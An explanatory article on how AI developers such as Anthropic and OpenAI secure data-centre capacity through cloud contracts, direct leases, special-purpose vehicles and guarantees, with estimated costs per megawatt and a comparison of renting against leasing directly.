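# Why AI developers are securing their own data centres, and how they pay for them

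## What does it mean for an AI developer to have its own data centre?

An AI data centre is a building or campus full of specialised chips that train AI models and run them for customers. The companies that train the most capable models (model developers, or "labs") used to rent nearly all their computing power from large cloud companies. Since 2025, two of the biggest labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, have been leasing whole data centres, specifying their design and obtaining chips more directly. A few developers own their sites outright. People tend to describe all of these quite different arrangements as labs getting "their own" data centres.

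On 12 November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised "a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure" (Anthropic, 2025), with data centres in Texas and New York that it was building with Fluidstack, a firm that rents out AI chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the project as the first major build-out that Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through partners such as Amazon and Google. A reader would naturally assume that Anthropic was about to spend $50 billion and would own what the money bought.

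Anthropic owns neither the buildings nor the chips. The clearest account of who paid for what is *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power. Across five sites, separate project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct the buildings, which they own. Fluidstack rents the buildings from them, and Anthropic rents from Fluidstack. Another company, AI XPV Platform, has arranged $34.5 billion of debt to buy the chips, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The two debts total $49.7 billion, very close to the figure Anthropic announced in November, though Anthropic gave no breakdown then, so the match may be partly luck. Others are investing the money because Anthropic has promised to pay rent for years, so the word "investment" is loosely accurate.

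### The four layers

It is easier to see what a lab has if one takes the data centre apart.

The bottom layer, which the industry calls land, power and shell, consists of the site, its connection to the electricity supply, and the building with its cooling, but not the computers. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares it to an unfurnished flat, where the landlord owns the walls, plumbing and wiring, and the tenant brings the furniture.

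The second layer is the chips and the network that connects them, which go out of date much faster than the building. In *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, which concerns a site in Ohio that OpenAI will rent, the chip maker NVIDIA expects several generations of chips to come and go over 20 years. This is a large part of why the building and the chips often have different owners. A pension fund that is happy to collect rent over 20 years may not want to invest in chips that are out of date in five.

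The third layer is daily operation, which includes keeping the power and cooling running, replacing failed machines and controlling who enters the building. The fourth is electricity. "Power" in "land, power and shell" means the right and the equipment to draw electricity at the site. The plant that generates it usually belongs to a utility, though some campuses have their own.

A lab can choose separately whether to own, lease or merely use each layer. Financial Express' *Anthropic's $35 billion Lambda Deal* describes a site in Nueces County, Texas, shared by four companies. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that has moved into data centres, is building the facility and will operate it. Nvidia holds the lease. Lambda has bought chips from Nvidia to install there and sells the computing power to Anthropic, which will not own or lease any part of the site.

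That one site involves most of the kinds of company in the business. Hut 8 is a site developer, which finds land and power and puts up the building. Lambda is a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI chips. CoreWeave, Nscale and Fluidstack are also neoclouds. Nvidia is a chip supplier, as are AMD and Broadcom, which helps design Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. The Texas site does not involve the hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Banks, insurers and private-credit funds back nearly all of these companies and lend most of the money.

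### From cloud contract to outright ownership

The table lists the main arrangements, from least to most control for the lab. Real deals are less clear-cut, and some combine features of two rows.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the capital | Who chooses the chips | Who has physical access | Who bears the loss if the capacity stands idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud contract | The cloud company | The cloud company; the lab picks from what is on offer | The cloud company | The cloud company, except for any minimum the lab has promised to spend |
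| Dedicated cloud capacity | The cloud company or neocloud, and its lenders | The two sides agree on them; the supplier buys them | The supplier and its landlord | The lab, for as long as it cannot cancel; then the supplier |
| Direct lease of a building | The landlord and its lenders for the building; the lab must find the money for chips | The lab | The lab and its contractors, with the landlord's staff | The lab during the lease, on the building and on its chips; the landlord afterwards |
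| Direct lease of building and chips | Investors, through companies that own the building and the chips | The lab, within what the chip supplier and lenders will support | The lab, or an operator working for it | The lab during the leases; if it defaults, any guarantor and then the lenders |
| Outright ownership | The owner, from its own cash or by borrowing | The owner | The owner | The owner; its lenders too if it fails |

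The last column depends on the contract terms as much as on the row. Anthropic has bought dedicated capacity from both Nscale and SpaceX. The Nscale deal covers 460 megawatts in West Virginia for six years, at about $45 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Ramps Up Infrastructure Spending Ahead Of IPO, Says Report*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic can leave the Nscale deal only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets, but can leave the SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. If demand for Claude collapsed in 2028, Anthropic would have to keep paying Nscale for idle chips, but it could cancel the SpaceX deal and SpaceX would have to find another customer.

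Physical access is the hardest detail for outsiders to establish. In June 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* relayed a report that Anthropic planned to lease and manage data centres itself. By October, the plan was called "Anthropic Direct" and outside partners would run the data centres, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarised Fortune's reporting on the company's share prospectus. Both versions count as a direct lease, but they differ in whose employees would have physical access to the machines.

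It can also be unclear who supplies the capital. In August 2026 the investment manager Macquarie (2026) announced a venture to build data centres for Anthropic. Its funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own the venture and provide "the majority of the equity for each project". Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, took this to mean that Anthropic will only pay rent and will not fund the sites at all. That is probably right in substance, but "majority" leaves open the possibility that another party, perhaps Anthropic, will provide some of the equity.

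Even the bottom row is not clear-cut. Epoch AI keeps a database of who owns the world's AI chips, and warns that it assigns ownership informally. Outside investors may own part of a data centre that the database credits to a technology company, and a company may have pledged a site it owns outright as security for a loan. When a lab rents computing power from a cloud company, the database counts it as the cloud company's, so a lab with enormous computing resources can appear to have hardly any.

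### Units, and the price of a gigawatt

The industry measures data centres by electrical power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about what a million American homes draw. Announcements often don't make clear whether a figure is IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers, or total facility power, which also includes cooling and losses. Total facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), so a site with one gigawatt of facility power has around 770 MW for its computers. Actual consumption is lower still, averaging 60–80% of capacity according to Epoch AI.

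Power is a poor guide to how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. Analysts therefore convert a site's chips into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100, the industry's standard chip a few years ago; Google's TPUv7 counts for about 2.3. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed Lake Mariner in New York State, one of the five sites behind the $50 billion announcement, at 42 MW of IT capacity, 59,000 H100-equivalents and a cost of $1.6 billion. At the same ratios, a full gigawatt would provide 1.4 million H100-equivalents and cost $38 billion.

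A gigawatt of IT capacity costs roughly $44 billion, according to Epoch AI's November 2025 estimate. Computers and networking account for $30 billion of this, and everything else (the building, cooling and electrical equipment, labour and land) for $14 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported that the brokerage Bernstein's estimate was $35 billion and Nvidia's was $50–60 billion. Bernstein attributed the gap to Nvidia already thinking of later, more expensive chips. Foxconn, which builds servers, has since given a figure of up to $47 billion for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Estimates also differ partly because they use different units. Epoch AI's falls to around $30 billion when measured per gigawatt of facility power.

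Roughly two-thirds of the money goes on chips, the part of a data centre that ages fastest. That share varies less between estimates than the total cost does. Foxconn's figure includes 3,557 racks of servers at about $9.1 million each, or $32 billion, which is 69% of its total. Epoch AI puts the share at 68%, and Bernstein puts it at 58%. Nscale's full campus in West Virginia will cost $71 billion including its own power plant, and chips account for $47 billion of that, or 66%.

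Chips make up an even larger share of the cost when it is measured annually. For a 2026 model of running costs, Epoch AI converted each purchase into an annual charge by multiplying its price by a factor that depends on the asset's lifespan and the cost of capital. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings. Multiplying the $30 billion and $14 billion above by these factors gives about $7.2 billion and $1.8 billion a year, so a company that owns only the building bears about a fifth of the annual capital cost.

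### What a headline figure can mean

When a lab "commits" $10 billion to data centres, the money may be capital expenditure, a lease or a purchase commitment. With capital expenditure, the lab pays for and owns an asset, writes off the cost over the years of use, and can sell it if plans change. With a lease, the $10 billion is the rent for the whole term, and someone else owns the asset throughout. A purchase commitment is a promise to buy goods or services later, and the stated amount may be a minimum, a maximum or a rough estimate.

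Newspapers and companies add different kinds of deals into one total. In September 2026 Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reported from a confidential prospectus that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" that sum with six partners. The total includes $252.5 billion in minimum purchases from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with Broadcom. It also includes "up to" $84.5 billion for computing capacity from xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel, and a supply agreement with AMD that Anthropic expected to exceed $20 billion. The $518 billion was widely reported as a minimum, but it includes the maximum Anthropic might spend with xAI. Anthropic must pay only the first two items, about 80% of the total, more or less whatever happens. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through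 2045* gives the same warning about a later total of $807 billion.

Deals reported separately can also involve the same money. The Texas site includes a lease for Hut 8, a chip sale for Nvidia and a $35 billion contract for Lambda. If all goes well, Anthropic's payments to Lambda will help cover the lease and the chips.

### Four terms in the contracts

A take-or-pay term obliges a customer to pay for capacity even if the customer doesn't use it. If a lab promises to spend at least $100 million a year with a cloud company and uses only $60 million worth, it still owes the other $40 million. Anthropic's agreement with Google works like this. In the words of the prospectus that Reuters saw, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference."

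A special-purpose vehicle, or SPV, is a company set up for one transaction that holds the asset, the lease and the debt. Suppose investors set up an SPV that borrows $400 million to buy chips and leases them to the lab for $100 million a year. Five years of rent would repay the loan with interest of about 8% a year. Because the SPV has no other business, its lenders can be repaid only from the rent or the sale of the chips, but the investors' other financial problems do not affect them.

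Suppose the lab stops paying after two years. The SPV still owes about $260 million, and the chips sell second-hand for $140 million, leaving a shortfall of about $120 million. A backstop is a third party's promise to cover specified payments or losses in a case like this. If the chip maker had promised to cover up to $150 million, it would pay the whole shortfall and the lenders would lose nothing. If the chips sold for only $80 million, the chip maker would pay the full $150 million and the lenders would lose about $30 million.

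A residual-value guarantee covers a shortfall in the asset's value, so the guarantor may have to pay even when the tenant has paid every bill. Say the rent was lower, and the SPV still owes $80 million when the lease ends. A guarantor has promised that the chips will be worth at least that much. They sell for $50 million, so the guarantor pays the $30 million difference.

Actual contracts mix the two. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* summarises a $63 billion deal of October 2026, under which a new company will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom will pay the difference. In the invented example, where $260 million is owed and the chips sell for $140 million, a similar promise would pay the lenders about $48 million, and they would lose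 the remaining $72 million.

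## Why did the labs rent from cloud companies, and why are they moving away?

For most of their history, OpenAI and Anthropic rented computing power from cloud companies that had also invested in them. This was much simpler than arranging leases, project companies and guarantees.

In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that its research needed a lot of capital for computing. It thought that building a product, the obvious way to raise money, would distract it, so it planned to license some of its technology instead, mainly through Microsoft.

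Anthropic, founded in 2021, made similar deals with Amazon and Google. The two companies agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion, and Anthropic then spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express.

Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a lab, which spends $800 million of it on that company's cloud. The cloud company gets a stake in the lab and $800 million of revenue, minus the cost of running the machines. The lab gets computing power that it had no other way to pay for. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, studied three of these partnerships in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). It counted more than $20 billion of investment across them, and noted that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *The FTC is concerned about Big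 Tech-AI startup partnerships*, this "circular spending" was one of the FTC's main worries.

The labs probably had little choice but to rent. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* relays a report that OpenAI later tried to build its own data centres, but lenders refused to fund them because of its heavy losses and unproven business. If OpenAI could not borrow on that scale after ChatGPT had made it famous, a small research company probably could not have done so in 2019.

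### How OpenAI's exclusive deal ended

Microsoft had two exclusive rights. It was the only company that could supply OpenAI's computing power, and its cloud was the only one that could offer OpenAI's models through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software use them. Microsoft gave up the supply right first, and only that right directly affects data centres. The table follows the terms published in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026).

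| Date | Who could supply OpenAI's computing | Where customers could get OpenAI's models | What Microsoft obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | Microsoft was the "preferred partner" for selling them | Exclusive supply, in return for investing $1 billion |
| 21 January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity; OpenAI could build some of its own, mainly for research and training | API on Microsoft's Azure cloud only | A "large" new Azure purchase |
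| 28 October 2025 | Anyone | API on Azure only; other products on any cloud | $250 billion of further Azure purchases |
| 27 April 2026 | Anyone, with Microsoft as "primary" cloud partner | Any cloud, normally Azure first | An end to the share of revenue it had paid OpenAI |

Microsoft's right of first refusal, which lasted only nine months, required OpenAI to give it the chance to supply any new capacity before turning to another company. In both 2025 agreements, OpenAI gained freedom to use other suppliers and promised to buy much more from Microsoft. The companies did not describe the purchases as made in exchange for that freedom, but they appear to have been. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) described the April agreement as an exchange in which Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell the models and stopped paying the revenue share.

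The April change had more to do with sales than with data centres. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, in a deal that also enlarged OpenAI's existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud, according to index.vn. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, then complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership limited OpenAI's reach among business customers. Microsoft reportedly considered suing over the Amazon deal, according to Windows Central, and the April agreement may have settled the matter.

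### Too little computing power to buy

The best-documented reason the labs are looking beyond cloud companies is that they could not get enough computing power from them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, became a hit in 2025, and Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted it. It limited free use of its products and raised some prices, The Indian Express reported. In September 2026 its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, called computing power "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that customer demand had consistently exceeded its available computing power. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has also said that her company could have grown faster with more computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*.

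Anthropic's accounts support the claim that its main problem is too many customers, although the company is about to sell shares and has reason to want investors to believe this. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on computing rose less than fourfold. Its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic had ordered that capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, when it could not have known how many customers it would have.

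The shortage is partly due to how Anthropic uses its computing power, though. At most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic could have served more people by training less, at least for a while, but a lab that stops training new models soon has an outdated product.

A shortage explains why a lab would buy from every seller, but the lab must have other reasons for leasing the building or the chips itself instead of signing another cloud contract.

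### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic gives one reason in its prospectus for depending less on cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it computing power but also need chips for their own AI products, and Anthropic warns that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". It adds that they could learn from its orders how its business works and use this to compete with it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic Direct, the programme of directly leased sites, is meant to reduce this dependence. Anthropic expects Direct to account for a growing share of its investment in computing and to bring "long-term economic advantages". In the draft that Reuters saw in September 2026, Anthropic was already describing a shift away from a cloud-only model.

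Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over anything they leave out. Anthropic's warning therefore shows that it has considered that Amazon or Google might hold back chips, not that either has done so. The nearest thing to evidence that they have is RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), which relays reports that the big cloud companies increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and that it is struggling to get enough capacity from them. Both reports may be true without the rivalry causing the shortage. The Indian Express instead attributes the shortage to long order backlogs at Amazon and Microsoft.

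The cloud companies also have good reasons to keep Anthropic supplied. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in it and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, and both have promised more. If Google withheld chips from Anthropic to help its own Gemini models, it would lose a large customer and damage its investment. It might still accept those losses if it thought it could win the market outright.

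OpenAI worries that its suppliers learn from working with it. Friar told Bloomberg that if OpenAI only bought from others, it would be "giving them our IP", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Letting Other Companies Tap Its Data Centers* reported. A cloud company that builds a very large cluster to OpenAI's requirements can sell the next one to a competitor. Friar also said that OpenAI might one day rent out computing power itself, roughly as Amazon does, although it was not actively looking at this. That would give it another reason to learn how to design data centres.

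Leasing data centres directly won't end Anthropic's dependence on its rivals, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Claude. Many businesses buy it through their existing accounts with these cloud companies, which keep a fee. According to Hindustan Times, these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and terms for these sales, and could steer customers towards their own models.

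Anthropic has also turned to a new rival when it needed chips quickly. It has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of the competing Grok models. PitchBook (2026) notes that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, and estimates that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3–5 billion. A sudden move would probably cost more now, because PitchBook made its estimate when the contract was worth $1.25 billion a month, and Tom's Hardware puts it at $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Anthropic seems to have cared more about getting the chips than about avoiding dependence on competitors.

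### Who has the electricity

A data centre needs a large connection to the power grid, which can take years to get. Bitcoin miners already had such connections, because mining means running warehouses full of computers around the clock. According to The Indian Express, former miners and neoclouds have land and power available and can bring computing power into service sooner than Amazon or Microsoft. This is why Hut 8 and another former miner, TeraWulf, are now building sites for Anthropic.

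To find power, Anthropic has looked at converting old coal plants and factories. It first wanted large sites, then considered sites of 200 megawatts, and later became open to sites as small as 50 megawatts, with batteries and natural gas to supplement the supply. People familiar with its plans told The Indian Express that it expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double this in 2027. Adding 3.5 gigawatts would take 70 sites of 50 megawatts each.

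Data centre sites are short of electricians as well as power. Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term* reports that Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, spoke of the need to train thousands of them. In upstate New York, TeraWulf was competing for electricians with the builders of the Buffalo Bills' football stadium. TeraWulf and Anthropic asked the local union for the names of electricians who would travel from elsewhere, knowing this would cost more.

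All this is a strong reason to deal with site developers, but a lab can use a developer's electricity without leasing anything. At Hut 8's site in Texas, Anthropic buys computing power from Lambda. Being more directly involved lets a lab get several jobs done at once. Anthropic is buying chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, as well as cooling systems and other equipment, while other companies are still putting up the buildings. The operators can then install everything as soon as the site is ready.

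### Design and choice of chips

The labs have sought a say in how their data centres are designed. Anthropic has hired people who built data centres for Google, and OpenAI reportedly agreed with SoftBank that it would control the design of a site in Texas that a SoftBank company will own. There is less evidence of why they want this. A likely reason is to suit the buildings to the way they train and run their models, but The Indian Express presents Anthropic's design work as another way to save time, rather than as a way to make Claude run better.

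A lab's preferred design is not always the best one. Fluidstack objected to some of Anthropic's designs because it feared that power fluctuations could cause an outage and damage equipment. Such fluctuations are a known problem in AI training, where thousands of chips may pause and restart together. The two companies found a solution, but a cloud company would normally have dealt with the problem without involving its customer.

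The labs have gained a wider choice of chips, mostly by adding suppliers. In mid-2024, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips. By June 2026 it was using several clouds and had turned to AMD, Cerebras and a chip of its own that it was developing with Broadcom, according to Summify's summary of an interview Friar gave that month. Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, and has written software that sends each job to the chips that suit it best. It gets Trainium through Amazon's cloud, so in that case renting widened its choice.

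Direct leasing makes the clearest difference with TPUs, Google's chips. Google offers them through its cloud, but Anthropic can also lease them through its deals with Broadcom, without Google running them. Anthropic still depends on Google to keep designing good chips.

### Bargaining power and security

The idea that the labs want more bargaining power comes mainly from analysts. Patrick Moorhead of Moor Insights & Strategy argued that a customer that can move its work between four kinds of chip "negotiates very differently" from one that cannot, as Mint reported. He was talking about Nvidia's prices, but the argument should apply to cloud companies too, because if Anthropic can lease a building in Indiana, Amazon has to offer it a better deal than the lease.

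Moorhead also warned that moving between chips is difficult, especially for training. And a customer can use the threat of leaving to bargain only before it signs a contract. Anthropic's take-or-pay agreement with Google commits it to at least $114.5 billion by 2033, so opening its own sites gives it bargaining power only over its next order. OpenAI's history with Microsoft fits the same pattern, since it had just promised Microsoft more business each time it won more freedom to buy elsewhere.

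Security would also be a sensible motive, but there is little evidence that it drove the decision. The reasons Forlini reports for Anthropic Direct are independence from competitors and economics. Security matters because a lab's most valuable possession is the weights of its models, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A lab that leases a whole building doesn't have to share it with strangers and can set stricter rules about who enters. But outside partners will manage the sites day to day, so the lab will still have to trust another company's staff around its machines. Anthropic's related fear that suppliers will "gain insight" into its business is about what a cloud company could learn from its customer's orders, without stealing anything.

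### The case for renting

Labs have to order computing power long before they know how much they will need. In December 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "cone of uncertainty" about future demand so wide that mistakes were hard to avoid. In a podcast early in 2026 he said a lab could go bankrupt if it misjudged its growth by a year, or if revenue grew fivefold in a year instead of tenfold.

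Suppose a lab takes in $5 billion this year, expects ten times as much next year, and orders $40 billion of computing power. If revenue grows only fivefold, which would be exceptional for most companies, the lab takes in $25 billion and owes $40 billion. It would survive this much more easily if it could hand back some of the computing power.

People often give this as a reason to rent from the cloud, and it is a good one for ordinary customers, who can stop paying when they stop using the machines. The labs' largest cloud contracts don't give them that freedom. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon run until 2036, and it can get out of them only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract. By contrast, it can leave the SpaceX deal after a short initial period. Amodei's worry is therefore an argument for short contracts, but Anthropic says that computing power bought at short notice usually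 costs more per unit.

A long cloud contract may still make it easier to switch chips. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, which offers other kinds of chip besides Trainium, and Anthropic can presumably move to newer chips as Amazon installs them. If it leases particular TPUs for five years, it has to pay for them even if much better chips come out in the third year.

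Friar made a different argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. She said OpenAI was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. If OpenAI borrowed $44 billion to build a gigawatt of capacity, it would have a large debt and many chips that lose value every year. When Oracle or Microsoft builds the capacity instead, that company takes on both, and OpenAI pays for the service over time. A direct lease protects the tenant's balance sheet less, because accounting rules usually require the tenant to record the future rent as a liability once a long lease begins.

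How much this protects OpenAI depends on what it has promised. Under a take-or-pay contract, it bears most of the risk of weak demand, even though someone else borrowed the money. Working with partners was also at least partly a necessity, despite Friar's word "deliberately". The Decoder reported her remark alongside the news that lenders had refused to finance OpenAI's own data centres. Still, OpenAI does seem to want to work with partners. In the June interview, Friar said the company was starting to invest in some sites built to its own specifications, but that cloud companies remained crucial because they kept it flexible and spared its capital.

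### More leases, and more cloud too

Anthropic has been moving towards direct leases for most of 2026. By February it was discussing at least 10 gigawatts of capacity over several years and planning to lease data centres itself, The Decoder reported. It has also held talks about leasing up to a gigawatt from a developer that the investment firm Apollo controls, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers*. Around 30 September it began signing purchase commitments and leases for Anthropic Direct.

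Anthropic's cloud contracts grew over the same weeks. In the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in late September, its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft were $252.5 billion. By early November they were about $276 billion, according to The Indian Express, and the ceiling on the SpaceX deal had risen from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion. Because these added commitments last into the 2030s, the increase suggests that Anthropic is not trying to leave the cloud.

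Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. The Broadcom equipment leases account for about $32 billion (31%), and the rest is for computing power that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX will run. The estimate is rough because it leaves out smaller deals and spreads most contracts evenly over their terms, although the payments will start low and rise. But even a fairly large error would leave Anthropic spending more on rented computing power than on leased equipment.

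OpenAI relies more on cloud companies. Close to half of its $34 billion in total costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), which relied on accounts published by the journalist Ed Zitron. Microsoft's annual report then showed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That sum includes revenue-share payments, but even if it had all been for computing, OpenAI would need more than ten years at that rate to use up the $250 billion of Azure services it agreed to buy in October 2025. Unless that contract runs for a very long time, OpenAI will soon be paying Microsoft more each year than it did when Microsoft was its only supplier.

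## Is a data centre of one's own cheaper than renting from a cloud company?

Anthropic tells investors that its directly leased sites will bring long-term economic advantages. Publicly known prices support this, but only weakly. Renting a megawatt of computing capacity from a neocloud costs Anthropic about $16 million a year, while leasing the chips and building directly would cost roughly $12 million. But the two figures are for different chips, and a few moderate disappointments would erase the saving. While computing power is scarce, getting machines running soon also matters more to Anthropic than which of the two prices it pays.

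### What a rented megawatt costs

Anthropic's contract with Nscale, at $45 billion for 460 megawatts over six years, comes to $16.3 million per megawatt-year (one megawatt of capacity for one year). According to Tom's Hardware, the prospectus gives a maximum of about $44.6 billion, which would make it $16.2 million. The price covers the chips, the building and the cost of running both. It presumably covers electricity too, since the West Virginia campus will generate its own from gas, as Measured AI's *Microsoft's Monarch Option* describes.

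The Lambda contract in Texas costs almost the same. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal* reports a six-year term and about 350 megawatts, which works out at $16.7 million per megawatt-year. The prospectus lists a total of $41.3 billion for Lambda, but only $34.9 billion of that depends on the lease of a facility. That portion is probably the Texas deal, which would put the price at $16.6 million per megawatt-year.

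Neither supplier has said whether its megawatts are IT capacity or total facility power. Lambda's 350 megawatts are probably IT capacity, because one of the two phases of the Texas site has 352 megawatts of IT capacity. Nscale's are probably IT capacity too, because otherwise it would be charging about 30% more than Lambda per megawatt of IT capacity for similar Nvidia hardware.

### What a directly leased megawatt would cost

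No single site has a complete public bill, so an estimate has to combine the terms of several deals.

The chips are the largest cost. The $34.5 billion of debt behind Anthropic's five-year chip lease pays for just over a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, according to Epoch AI. If the debt covers the full price and buys exactly one gigawatt of IT capacity, and the chips are worth nothing after five years, each megawatt costs $34.5 million, or $6.9 million a year.

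Most of that debt carries 5.75% interest. A small part carries 8.5%, and the rest carries one percentage point more than the yield on US government bonds. If those bonds yield 4%, the average interest rate is about 6%. Repaying $34.5 million at 6% in equal annual instalments over five years takes $8.2 million a year, of which an average of $1.3 million is interest.

For the cost of the building, Anthropic's lease in Hawesville, Kentucky, is a better guide than Hut 8's Texas site, because Anthropic itself agreed to the rent. Quartz (2026) valued that lease, which is directly with TeraWulf and was announced by the company on 6 July 2026, at about $19 billion over 20 years for 401 megawatts, or $2.4 million per megawatt-year. The rent at Hut 8's site is lower, at $1.9 million per megawatt-year, based on a total of $19.6 billion for two 15-year leases with 352 megawatts of IT capacity each.

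TeraWulf told the state of Kentucky that a 3% local tax on electricity purchases for its site there would raise about $7 million a year, which implies an annual electricity bill of about $233 million. If TeraWulf passes that bill on, Anthropic would pay $0.6 million per megawatt-year for electricity.

TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 people at the site, and Anthropic will add staff but hasn't said how many. If there are 200 in all and each costs $200,000 a year, staff add $0.1 million. Repairs, spare parts, insurance and the operator's fee are harder to estimate, and the $1 million allowed for them, about 3% of the price of the chips, is a guess.

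| Cost | $ million per megawatt-year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.9 | TPU debt, spread over five years |
| Interest | 1.3 | 6% on that debt |
| Building | 2.4 | Anthropic's Kentucky lease |
| Electricity | 0.6 | Tax estimate for the Kentucky site |
| Staff | 0.1 | Assumes 200 people at $200,000 each |
| Repairs, insurance, operator | 1.0 | Assumption |
| **Direct lease, total** | **12.3** | |
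| **Rented from Nscale** | **16.3** | $45 billion, 460 MW, six years |

On these assumptions, leasing directly saves $4 million per megawatt-year, about a quarter of the rental price. Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, an investment note for 22V Research, also puts the two rentals at about $16 million, and a "powered shell" at $2 million. The $2 million figure is a useful check on the building rent, but the difference between it and the $16 million isn't a saving, because the shell has no chips in it.

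The saving may be larger, because $34.5 million per megawatt may overstate the cost of the chips. The five buildings intended for them have 1,428 megawatts of IT capacity. If the chips fill all five, they cost $24 million per megawatt. TeraWulf's estimate for Kentucky is similar, at about $10 billion for the whole site, or $25 million per megawatt. At that price, a direct lease would cost about $10 million per megawatt a year.

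Owning the building might be cheaper still. TeraWulf expects to spend $9.5–10 million per megawatt on construction, so Anthropic's rent would cover that in about four years, before TeraWulf's interest and other expenses. Epoch AI multiplies a building's construction cost by 0.13 to estimate its annual cost to the owner, which gives about $1.3 million per megawatt at the $10 million figure. Anthropic will therefore pay TeraWulf about $1.1 million more per megawatt each year than the building would cost a lab that could borrow on the terms this factor assumes and find its own power connection. The Kentucky site has a connection because it used to be an aluminium smelter.

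### How much of the gap is the cloud company's profit?

Nscale will install Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, while the direct lease is for TPUs. A megawatt of each does a different amount of work, so the $4 million is not a measure of Nscale's profit margin. If a megawatt rented from Nscale does a third more work, the two options cost the same per unit of work, and if it does 50% more, renting is cheaper.

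The saving from cutting out the neocloud is the difference between Nscale's price and what Anthropic would pay to lease Vera Rubin chips directly, with everything else the same. Measured AI estimates that Nvidia's racks cost roughly $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the direct lease would cost $16.0 million per megawatt-year, almost exactly what Nscale charges. At Foxconn's figure of $32 billion, it would cost $11.7 million. The saving is therefore between almost nothing and $4.6 million per megawatt-year, depending on which rack price is right. If Measured AI's is, almost all of the saving in the table comes from choosing Google's chips over Nvidia's.

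The neocloud also earns part of its margin by taking on risks, such as broken chips, that a lab leasing its own chips would have to deal with itself. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic pays Nscale only for capacity that Anthropic has accepted, and can leave if Nscale misses its availability targets.

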